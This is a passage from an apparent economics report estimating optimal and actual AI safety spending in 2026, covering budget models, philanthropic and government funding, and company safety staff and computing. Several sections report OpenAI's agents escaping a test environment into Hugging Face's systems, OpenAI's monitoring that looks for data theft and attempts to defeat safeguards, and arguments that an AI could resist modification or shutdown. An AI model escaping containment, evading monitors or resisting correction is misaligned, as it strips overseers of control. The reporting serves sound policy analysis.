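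One poll, reported in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026), did mention a sacrifice. Most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI. That shows some willingness to give something up, but a national lead over China has no set dollar value, and a voter who doubts that the lead matters gives up nothing by choosing safety.

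A conjoint survey, in which people choose between policies that differ in several features at once, could produce a dollar figure. Researchers use the choices to work out how much each feature matters to people. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method in seven countries, varying whether policies put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies oversaw AI, and whether the rules were national or international. Cost wasn't among the features. If the researchers had added a yearly tax, they could have calculated how large a tax people would accept in return for a safer policy.

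Jones's proposal of $100 billion a year comes to about $300 per American, a sum that survey respondents could easily consider. They would find the benefit much harder to judge. People's estimates of AI risk depend heavily on the wording of the question, so their answers about paying to reduce that risk by 0.05 percentage points might not mean much either.

### When nobody knows the odds

Jones's equation requires the probability of an AI catastrophe, which nobody knows. In standard economics, a government can use its average estimate as if it were the known probability, as long as it has to choose once and can't learn more.

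Many people don't behave this way. They would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn with an unknown mixture. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. Lashkari suggests replacing Jones's objective with a cautious one, in which society chooses the action a that gives the best result under the worst believable probabilities:

max over a, min over π in Π, of π(a)u_EC(a) + (1 − π(a))u_N(a)

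Here π(a) is the chance of an existential catastrophe if society takes action a, and Π is the set of possibilities it takes seriously. The two u terms are well-being with and without the catastrophe.

Suppose the believable risks run from 0.38% to 5%, with all of the risk falling within ten years. In Jones's model with consistent units, a government that used the average of those two figures would spend 1.4% of GDP a year. An ambiguity-averse government would plan for the 5% risk and spend 8.3% of GDP. If it also found the AI researchers' mean answer of 16.2% believable, it would spend 21%.

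The budget therefore depends on the most pessimistic estimate on the list, and people disagree about which estimates belong there. Lashkari quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who complained that many questions in the researchers' survey took the perspective of people worried about existential risk. A government that agreed with him might leave out the survey's figures.

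Doubt about whether safety spending works, by contrast, favors spending less. Suppose the government also thinks it possible that the risk is 5% and that safety spending does nothing. That is then the worst case at any budget, and spending only makes people poorer in it, so the cautious rule recommends spending nothing. Ambiguity aversion is therefore a reason to spend more only for someone who is unsure about the danger but fairly confident that the spending works, and hardly anyone is in that position with AI.

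A better argument for spending under uncertainty is that a government can stop a programme that isn't working. Suppose Shulman and Thornley's programme has a 10% chance of working as they assume and otherwise achieves nothing. At $33 trillion per percentage point, the expected benefit is $330 billion, which doesn't justify spending $400 billion. But if the government could learn whether the programme worked by spending $40 billion in the first year, it would spend the rest only if it did. The expected cost would then fall to $76 billion, well below the expected benefit.

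The example assumes that a year is enough to find out what works, which is optimistic because nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen. Still, it supports starting with a moderate budget and spending a good part of it on measurement. Jones's model can't represent this choice because it sets one level of spending for the whole period.

### Safety without slower AI

In Jones's budget model, AI arrives at the same time and brings the same benefits however much society spends on safety. Lashkari doubts that safety spending can be separated from AI development in this way, because most of the proposals in a well-known 2024 article by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would also affect development. For example, a company required to test a model before releasing it would have to pay the testers and would also release the model later.

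The cost of delaying AI could be much larger than a safety programme's budget. If a year's delay costs Americans $8 trillion, as the inputs of Jones's growth model imply, a $1 billion testing programme that delayed AI by one week would cost about 150 times its budget.

Lashkari sketches a model in which society chooses its spending on AI development, T, and on safety, x, together:

V(z, s) = max over x and T of [1 − π(x, z, s)] × (u(z − T − x) + βE[V(z′, s′) | T, x])

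V is the value of the future, z is what society has available to spend, and s is what it knows about the danger. Both kinds of spending reduce today's consumption and affect what society will have (z′) and know (s′) in the next period. Lashkari puts no numbers into the model, but the model shows what a full answer would need.

Lashkari also thinks climate change may be a useful comparison, alongside Jones's comparison with the pandemic. He puts current American spending on climate mitigation and prevention at 0.6–1.2%, apparently of GDP, though climate change has more predictable trends and more concrete harms than AI. That would be about $180–370 billion a year, well above Jones's $100 billion for AI. AI investment was about 1% of GDP when Lashkari wrote, so Jones's baseline budget of 15.8% would have been about 16 times as large.

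The economist Joshua Gans, who attended the conference on transformative AI where Jones's paper was discussed, goes further in an online post. He argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI progress dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right about the method, a separate safety budget would not reduce the risk, and reducing it would mean giving up economic growth.

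Gans then uses the same premise to argue that the risk is smaller than people fear, because people have no reason to threaten a superintelligent AI that is so valuable to them. Unless it stopped being valuable, the AI would have no reason to kill them to pre-empt a threat to its existence, which is its motive in the usual story.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because AI as a whole may be valuable while any particular system is replaceable, and companies retire old models whenever they have better ones. Shulman and Thornley also point out that an AI could resist being modified as well as switched off, because a modified system might no longer pursue its original goal. People would be most eager to modify a valuable system that had started to misbehave. Gans does think malicious people will be able to do serious harm with AI before superintelligence arrives, and he wants that risk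 to get more attention.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

If making AI safer partly means slowing it down, the delay may also have value. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies a technology that speeds up growth but may turn out to be harmful, and that industries can adopt one by one. If a disaster reveals the harm, some of the industries already using the technology can't give it up. It is therefore better to hold back while society learns, since each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming.

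In their example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and if it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using it could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times an industry's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. If the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, the best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption.

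If the new technology raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does proportionally more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth means a worse disaster. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the present, so a short delay matters less. Private companies would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage.

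The 60-year adoption period in the example is not a policy recommendation. The example's disasters include disinformation, unemployment and cyberattacks, which people survive, and its growth rates are far below the 10% or 30% in other models. The result also assumes that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early use might speed up learning, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse.

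Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that society discovers harms only by using AI. In the paper's two-period model, using AI brings a benefit b in each period and, if it is harmful, damage d. Wider use in the first period makes society more likely to discover any harm.

Suppose b is 1, d is 5 and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without learning, society should use AI only if the chance of harm is below 20%. If society can learn by using AI and can give it up again, it should adopt fully if the chance is below about 32%, because finding out whether to continue justifies some expected loss from early use. The formula in Gans's draft would give 46% because of a sign error.

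If society can't reverse adoption, full adoption is best only when the chance of harm is below about 12%. At a 20% chance, society should adopt halfway and wait for more information.

Extinction is the extreme case of irreversible harm, and nobody would be left to learn from it. Gans's argument for moving quickly therefore applies to the harms he has in mind, which are job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. It would extend to extinction only if wider use of AI produced warnings first, such as a failed attempt by an AI to escape human control.

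*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. A company decides how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back down, and it may care too little about harm to others. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company will learn or what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by limiting how much the technology can grow in each period and adjusting that limit as evidence arrives. If the number of technology levels is finite, this is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later.

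Their main result concerns learning alone, but they also consider a dangerous technology that people can make safe over time, for example through safety research. Harms may be harder to fix once the technology operates at a larger scale. If so, research funding and limits on speed work better together, because slower growth gives researchers longer to find solutions while the problem is still manageable. The price of reducing risk by a percentage point would then depend on how fast companies are moving as well as on how much anyone spends.

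## What foundations and governments spend

Foundations and governments will spend roughly $1.3 billion in 2026 on making an AI catastrophe less likely. The figure could be anywhere from $0.9 billion to $2 billion, mostly because funders announce grants long before anyone spends the money. On the central estimate, more than half comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving.

The world spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017. By 2020 it was spending about $50 million a year, the figure that Growiec and Prettner used.

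### What counts as safety spending

These totals cover work meant mainly to lower the chance that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers a large part of humanity. This work includes research on making AI systems do what people intend, tests for dangerous abilities, protection of models against theft, policy work, and training for people who want to enter the field. The totals exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

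Several large sums fall just outside this definition, including spending on biosecurity. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports more than $150 million of biosecurity grants by about early September, up from $65 million in all of 2025. Some of that work would protect people from a pathogen designed with AI, but it would be just as useful against one designed without AI. Shulman and Thornley costed biodefence separately from AI safety, so leaving it out keeps the figures comparable with theirs.

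Spending by the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is harder to classify. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI cofounder who runs the Foundation's "AI resilience" programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for this work. The programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people, but he didn't say how much would go to each. Only model safety clearly fits the definition. Some of the cybersecurity money might also prevent an AI disaster, though probably one that most people would survive.

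Other funders care more about AI's effects on society than about catastrophe. Almeida (2026) reported that ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, had committed $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, a coalition that wants civil society to have a say in how AI changes American life. In 2026, the OpenAI Foundation committed another $50 million to its People-First AI Fund for community organisations (OpenAI Foundation, *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, 2026).

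| Spending outside the definition | Amount in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants | $150 million, by about early September |
| OpenAI Foundation's other resilience grants | $190 million, if model safety gets a quarter of $250 million |
| Humanity AI | $100 million, the average over five years |
| People-First AI Fund | $50 million |

Counting all four would raise philanthropic spending from about $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion. The total for technical research alone would be much lower than $1.1 billion, but it is hard to say how much lower because Coefficient Giving reports technical research, security and the training of new researchers as a single sum.

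### The main funders

The table gives each funder's donations in 2025 and forecast donations for 2026, as of August 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses from grant records and public announcements.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | 2026, $ million | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | Its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | First half of the year, doubled |
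| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Early grants of $130 million, roughly doubled |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Announced plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Middle of a planned $20–40 million |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | First round of grants only |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Guess |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | 10 | $30 million raised over three years |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | First half of the year, doubled |
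| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 | Plan to multiply its small grants by ten |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | 3 | Guess |
| Total | 554 | 1,793 | |

Most of these organisations pass on money from a few rich people. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly distributes the fortune that Dustin Moskovitz made at Facebook and is giving away with his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his wife Wendy fund Schmidt Sciences. Longview mostly advises other wealthy donors on where to give.

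Some of the 2025 figures are too high. The $400 million for Coefficient Giving is the sum of its public grants from two funds, one of which also pays for work on other catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving puts the total at $351 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $34 million to 89 organisations, but only about $29 million went to AI. With both corrections, the 2025 total falls to about $500 million.

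Zero is the correct figure for the OpenAI Foundation in 2025 under this definition. The Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations in December 2025, but for purposes unrelated to catastrophic risk.

Longview's forecast is the least certain of the large ones. According to its website, Longview had given a total of $89 million to work on AI risk since 2018 by the end of 2025, and $266 million by June 2026. Doubling the $177 million difference gives roughly $350 million for 2026. That assumes donors will give as much in the second half of the year as in the first, which nobody can know when a few people provide most of the money.

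The $89 million is also hard to reconcile with a Longview staff member's statement that it had directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. Those two years could account for nearly all of the $89 million, leaving almost nothing for 2018 to 2023. The $60 million may include Longview's grants on nuclear weapons. Or the website may have been out of date at the end of the year, in which case some of the $177 million belongs to 2025.

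Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give away up to $100 million in 2026, but the plan doesn't appear to be limited to AI. Macroscopic also funds animal welfare and work on democracy.

### When the money is spent

Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. But these commitments are promises to pay, and many cover several years.

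Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three. The two grants total more than $138 million but average only about $58 million a year. The largest grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, which will need time to hire people before it can spend that much.

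A simple way to estimate annual spending from commitments is to assume that recipients spend half of each grant in the year they get it and half in the next. Coefficient Giving's share of 2026 spending is then half of $1 billion plus half of $351 million, or about $680 million. If recipients instead spend each grant evenly over three years, the 2024 commitments of $168 million also count, and the estimate falls to about $510 million. Even that could be too high for 2026, because much of the money was committed in August or later.

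Coefficient Giving's overall budget also suggests that it will spend less than $1 billion on AI safety. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* quotes its chief executive, Alexander Berger, as expecting to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. The other half has to cover more than $150 million of biosecurity, farm animal welfare and everything else, which leaves at most about $850 million for AI safety. The two statements may differ because Berger was counting payments and his colleagues were counting commitments, or because plans grew in between.

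Longview's Frontier AI Fund raised $20 million in its first nine months and paid out $11.1 million to the 18 organisations it supports, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. Counting donations to the fund instead of its payouts would nearly double the estimate of its spending.

Very large gifts and pledges can distort the total much more. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, received cryptocurrency worth $665 million. If that counted as spending in the year it arrived, the 2021 total would be higher than any later year's until 2026. The table above doesn't include the institute, and spending a tenth of the gift each year would add about $67 million to the annual total. Zaremba says the OpenAI Foundation expects to invest $25 billion in AI resilience and medical research, but he gives no end date and no split between the two, so the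 sum can't be converted into an annual safety budget.

### Money that appears twice

Funders often give to other funders, so some money appears in more than one row of the table. Lightcone Commons gets its initial funding from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety and has begun to make small grants. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, a crowdfunding site. Open Philanthropy provided about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022.

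Dropping Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund removes $33 million from the 2026 total. That is too much because all four also have other donors, but the error is tiny compared with the uncertainty about Coefficient Giving and Longview.

Open Philanthropy's and Longview's totals may also overlap. Open Philanthropy gave Longview about $16 million in October 2024 for general support. If Longview passed some of this on as grants rather than spending it all on its own staff, both totals could include the same dollars.

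Adding the income of research organisations to the donations of funders would be a worse mistake, because it would count the same money twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main backers of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that looks for weaknesses in AI systems. All three are already in the table. Another backer is a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so part of FAR.AI's money comes from AI companies.

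### Governments

Public money for AI safety goes mainly to government institutes that test advanced models, and to research grants. Britain was early to fund such an institute, announcing £100 million in April 2023 for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. This was a launch sum rather than an annual budget, and it comes to about $67 million a year if spread over two years.

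The institute also oversees the Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that this took the project's resources to more than £27 million, or about $36 million. The first round supported 60 projects in eight countries. The money has to pay for at least two rounds, and part of it comes from companies, so the total is not a measure of yearly government spending. Without OpenAI's share, the remaining £21 million or so still includes money from other private backers.

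Business Today (2026) notes that the grants go through the institute's existing grantmaking process. Some or all of the project's public money may therefore already be in the institute's budget, so adding the two without checking could count that money twice.

Canada's part in the project is small. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian studies that will each receive $165,000 for a year, presumably in Canadian dollars. The total is $660,000 for the first year, and a possible second year would bring it to $1.3 million. The four studies bring the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme to 16 projects.

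In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $20 million programme of AI safety research for 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of it, so the public share was $15 million, or $7.5 million a year. The NSF spends around $1 billion a year on computer science, and much of the research it funds has some bearing on AI reliability. Counting even 5% of that spending as safety research would add $50 million a year. Whether to count it is a matter of judgement, because a study of why image classifiers fail may or may not help control a much more capable system.

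British research funding raises the same difficulty. In 2022 the country's main research funder announced £117 million for centres to train at least 500 doctoral students in AI. Trustworthy AI is only one of the centres' subjects, which range from health and farming to defence, so counting the whole grant would greatly overstate Britain's spending on safety.

The United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have also set up public bodies that work on AI safety. Some of their work, such as writing technical standards or helping companies follow the law, has little to do with catastrophe, so their full budgets would overstate spending under this definition.

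The totals below therefore use an assumed figure for government spending instead of a sum of budgets. The low case is $70 million, which is about what Britain's launch funding comes to per year, and it counts nothing from other governments. The central case of $150 million assumes that all other governments together spend about as much as Britain, plus a little for research grants. The high case is $300 million. These are guesses, but governments would have to spend several times the central figure to change the overall conclusion.

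Money may not be the only limit on government work. Berger said that the American and British institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and he sees philanthropy as a way to pay for safety work until regulators are ready. As the head of a foundation that funds this work, he has an interest in that view. But nonprofits have done at least one job that might be expected of a regulator. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in researchers from Redwood and the evaluation group METR to investigate. Redwood had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

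### The total for 2026

| $ million | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 510 | 680 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 180 | 265 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation, model safety only | 30 | 60 | 125 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 65 | 100 |
| Smaller funders | 50 | 60 | 90 |
| All philanthropy | 800 | 1,130 | 1,665 |
| Governments (assumed) | 70 | 150 | 300 |
| Total | 870 | 1,280 | 1,965 |

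The low case spreads Coefficient Giving's grants over three years and includes only what Longview had reported by June. It assumes that a quarter of the OpenAI Foundation's first $130 million goes to model safety, that Macroscopic's spending stays at its 2025 level, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund spends the low end of its planned range. The high case uses the funders' forecasts, does not correct for double counting, and assumes that half of the OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million goes to model safety.

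In the central case, recipients spend Coefficient Giving's grants over two years, and model safety gets a quarter of the $250 million. The figures for Longview and Macroscopic are midway between their low and high estimates. The central case spreads only Coefficient Giving's grants over time, so its total is somewhat too high if the other funders also make many multi-year grants.

On the same basis, philanthropic spending was about $400 million in 2025, so it has nearly tripled in a year. Growth was much slower between 2020 and 2023, when spending rose from about $50 million to $80 million. The 2023 total consists of about $46 million for AI safety from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. The $1.13 billion for 2026 is about 14 times the 2023 total, although that total leaves out some smaller donors.

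This growth depends heavily on a few people. Coefficient Giving provides 60% of the philanthropic money in the central case, so the total could fall by more than half if Moskovitz and Tuna withdrew their funding.

New donors may make the field less dependent on them. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. TNW traces this figure to Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold roughly $370 billion in charitable assets and assumed that they would give away a tenth each year. If 3% of the $40 billion went to AI safety, total spending on it would almost double. But the estimate depends on the value of shares in the two companies, and a fall in that value would leave less money for checking their products.

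Coefficient Giving is preparing for this money by trying to enlarge the field now, because organisations need time to hire and plan. It has also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. A $10 million grant for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety took 12 days from the first conversation. Less checking may let more weak projects through, though Coefficient Giving still expects to turn down many good proposals. It says its main constraint is staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

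## What AI companies spend on safety

AI companies will probably spend about $1.2 billion in 2026 on making an AI catastrophe less likely, roughly as much as foundations and governments combined. This estimate is based on staff numbers and computing costs, and the real figure could be as low as $0.3 billion or nearly as high as $5 billion. The companies publish little that would narrow the range.

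### What the companies disclose

Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026 when it filed to go public. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports operating expenses of about $17 billion for the first half of the year. Of this, $8.95 billion went to computing and infrastructure, $3.15 billion to staff, and $3.17 billion to sales, marketing and partnerships. The staff and computing totals include safety researchers' pay and the cost of their experiments, but don't list them separately.

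Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. That duty doesn't include a minimum safety budget. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay real costs for safety. He thinks it was trying to look normal to investors.

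A journalist made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which it paid to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company was investing "aggressively" in alignment research but gives no dollar amount.

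The companies are more open about what they give to outsiders. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, lists OpenAI's $7.5 million for the British-led Alignment Project and a Google DeepMind fund that gives researchers $5–15 million a year. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer researchers free use of their models, usually worth up to $1,000. The grants with published figures total less than $25 million a year.

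### Safety staff

For the same index, the institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked in their safety teams. Of the five companies that took part, only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. It has "10+" people in a team that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into breaking its rules. So the only official headcount covers work that mostly falls outside the previous section's definition of safety spending.

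The best available count is what Olson (2026) called a rough estimate, in her newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* summarises her results as about 373 people working full-time on safety, out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which is 3.4%. OpenAI had around 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

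Anthropic's 170 looks low, since the company told the Future of Life Institute that it has several safety teams, working on alignment, how models function internally, testing for dangerous abilities, safeguards and other areas. OpenAI's 200 may be too high for this report's purposes if it includes people who mainly keep ChatGPT from giving harmful answers. Mentat complains that what the count measures isn't defined.

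### The promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Outsiders might have been able to check whether it kept that promise.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never got the promised computing power. They said it received far less, from the company's regular computing budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Quartz, citing the same reporting, adds that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. The company later said the promise covered AI safety in general, not one team.

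Nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. One of Fortune's sources said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. Even on the most generous reading, the team's share of OpenAI's computing power would have shrunk as the company added more, because the 20% was based on what OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's computing power doubled every year, a team that received 20% of the 2023 amount each year would have had 20% of the total in the first year but only 2.5% in the fourth. At 5% a year, its share in the fourth year would have been about 0.6%.

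A promise of 20% of current computing would cost far more. Anthropic spends about $18 billion a year on computing, so 20% would be $3.6 billion, three times the central estimate for the whole industry. Its computing costs are rising quickly and were only $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) puts the company's computing commitments at $518 billion over the next decade, and 20% of that would average about $10 billion a year.

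### An estimate for 2026

The estimate multiplies the number of safety staff by what each one costs, then adds the computing power they use.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff working on catastrophic risk | 300 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Cost per person | $0.6 million | $1 million | $1.25 million |
| Total staff cost | $180 million | $500 million | $1,250 million |
| Computing, as a multiple of staff cost | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
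| Computing cost | $90 million | $700 million | $3,500 million |
| Total | $270 million | $1,200 million | $4,750 million |

The low headcount assumes that about a fifth of the people Olson counted work on ordinary product safety. The central headcount adds staff at Meta and other companies, and some people hired since March. The high headcount assumes that she missed most of the people who belong in the count. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* estimates that 2,000–3,500 people worldwide work full-time on AI safety, so in the high case companies would employ 29–50% of them.

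The same source gives a cost of $300,000–600,000 per person for researchers one grade above entry level, which is probably too low for the leading companies. Anthropic's staff costs are running at $6.3 billion a year. If it had 5,000 employees, a guess that is probably too high, the average would be $1.26 million each. That average probably includes shares granted to staff, which have risen sharply in value, and safety researchers may earn more or less than their colleagues.

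Computing is the weakest part of the estimate. Anthropic spends 2.8 times as much on computing as on staff, and the high case assumes that safety teams do the same. But much of that computing is used to answer customers' questions. The central case assumes that half is used this way, and that safety researchers get a share of the rest in proportion to their pay. The superalignment team's experience suggests that they may get less. The low case assumes less computing for this reason, and because some safety jobs, such as writing policies, need few chips.

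EA Crux Project's *Frontier Lab Cost Structure* estimates annual safety spending at $400–700 million for Anthropic, $300–600 million for Google DeepMind, and 1–3% of the budget for OpenAI, which would be about $340 million to $1 billion of its 2025 costs. The total is between $1 billion and $2.3 billion. These figures are also guesses and may use a wider definition of safety, but they suggest that the low case is too low.

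By central estimates, companies provide about half of the $2.5 billion spent on AI safety worldwide. Anthropic alone is spending about five times the central estimate of the whole industry's safety spending on sales, marketing and partnerships.

### Counting more kinds of safety work

The total rises several-fold if it includes everything companies might call safety. The most important addition is monitoring AI agents inside the companies. OpenAI expanded this work in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. These look for data theft, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

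OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. This figure is unrelated to the 2023 promise, which was about research. At that rate, every $5 billion spent running monitored models adds $1 billion to safety spending, but it isn't clear how much work OpenAI monitors. Much of this spending arguably belongs in the main estimate, since its purpose is to catch models acting against their developers' wishes. The table lists it separately because its size is so uncertain and the wider system started late in the year.

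OpenAI's 2025 costs and Anthropic's 2026 costs total about $68 billion. Roughly $35 billion of that is for computing, if computing is all that OpenAI pays Microsoft for. The percentages in the last three rows are invented to show how much the definition can matter.

| Work counted | Assumption | Added per year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and testing aimed at catastrophic risk | Central estimate, all companies | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
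| Monitoring of AI agents | 20% of $5 billion of computing | $1.0 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Cybersecurity | 1% of the two companies' costs | $0.7 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Content filtering | 3% of their computing | $1.0 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Training that makes products usable | 10% of their computing | $3.5 billion | $7.4 billion |

Training is the largest addition because the same process that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests also teaches it to follow instructions and write clearly. A company that wanted to report a large safety budget could count all of this training, and could probably have kept a promise of 20% by doing so.

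Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Delaying training can cost much more. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. At its 2025 rate, the company spends about $1.3 billion every two weeks. The pause wasted only part of that, since most of the business carried on, but a tenth would be $130 million. The totals above don't include the cost of delay.

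### Safety's share of research

In the 2024 article that Lashkari discussed, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted this spending to be comparable to spending on AI capabilities. They chose the one-third figure as a judgement about priorities and didn't derive it from the value of the lives at risk or from what the money would achieve, so it isn't what economists would call an optimal safety budget.

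If research makes up between a third and a half of OpenAI's and Anthropic's costs, the two companies spend $23–34 billion a year on it. The target of a third would then be about $8–11 billion, six to nine times the central estimate for all companies. Their actual share is probably below 5%. They would almost meet the target on the widest count in the table, but most of the training that makes products usable shouldn't count, because Bengio and colleagues had in mind research on problems such as honesty, robustness and testing for dangerous abilities.

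Growiec and Prettner used an older estimate that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. Newer figures cover only the leading companies. The Future of Life Institute extended researcher Zach Stein-Perlman's list of company publications that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misuse or misaligned AI.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
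| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 22 | 40 | 41 | 24 |

The institute found no such publications from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. At the pace of the first five months, the 2026 total would be about 58 publications, roughly 40% more than in 2025. Anthropic's computing costs nearly quadrupled from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Published safety research therefore seems to be growing much more slowly than the companies, although some of the newer safety work, such as monitoring, may never lead to a paper.

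*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) measures safety's share of each lab's research publications rather than the number of safety papers. It used an AI model to classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers from their titles. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic. Anthropic published more safety papers each year from 2023 to 2025, so its share probably fell because its output on other topics, including its products, grew faster.

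For Google DeepMind, both sources cover 2023 to 2025. The institute's 33 safety papers equal about 14% of the 233 papers, though some of the 33 may not be among the 233. That is well above 1–3%, and above safety's 3.4% share of staff in Olson's count. This may be partly because companies keep their best methods for building more capable models secret but have much less to lose by publishing safety work. If so, safety's share of a company's publications is likely to be higher than its share of the research budget.

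### Whether safer products prevent catastrophes

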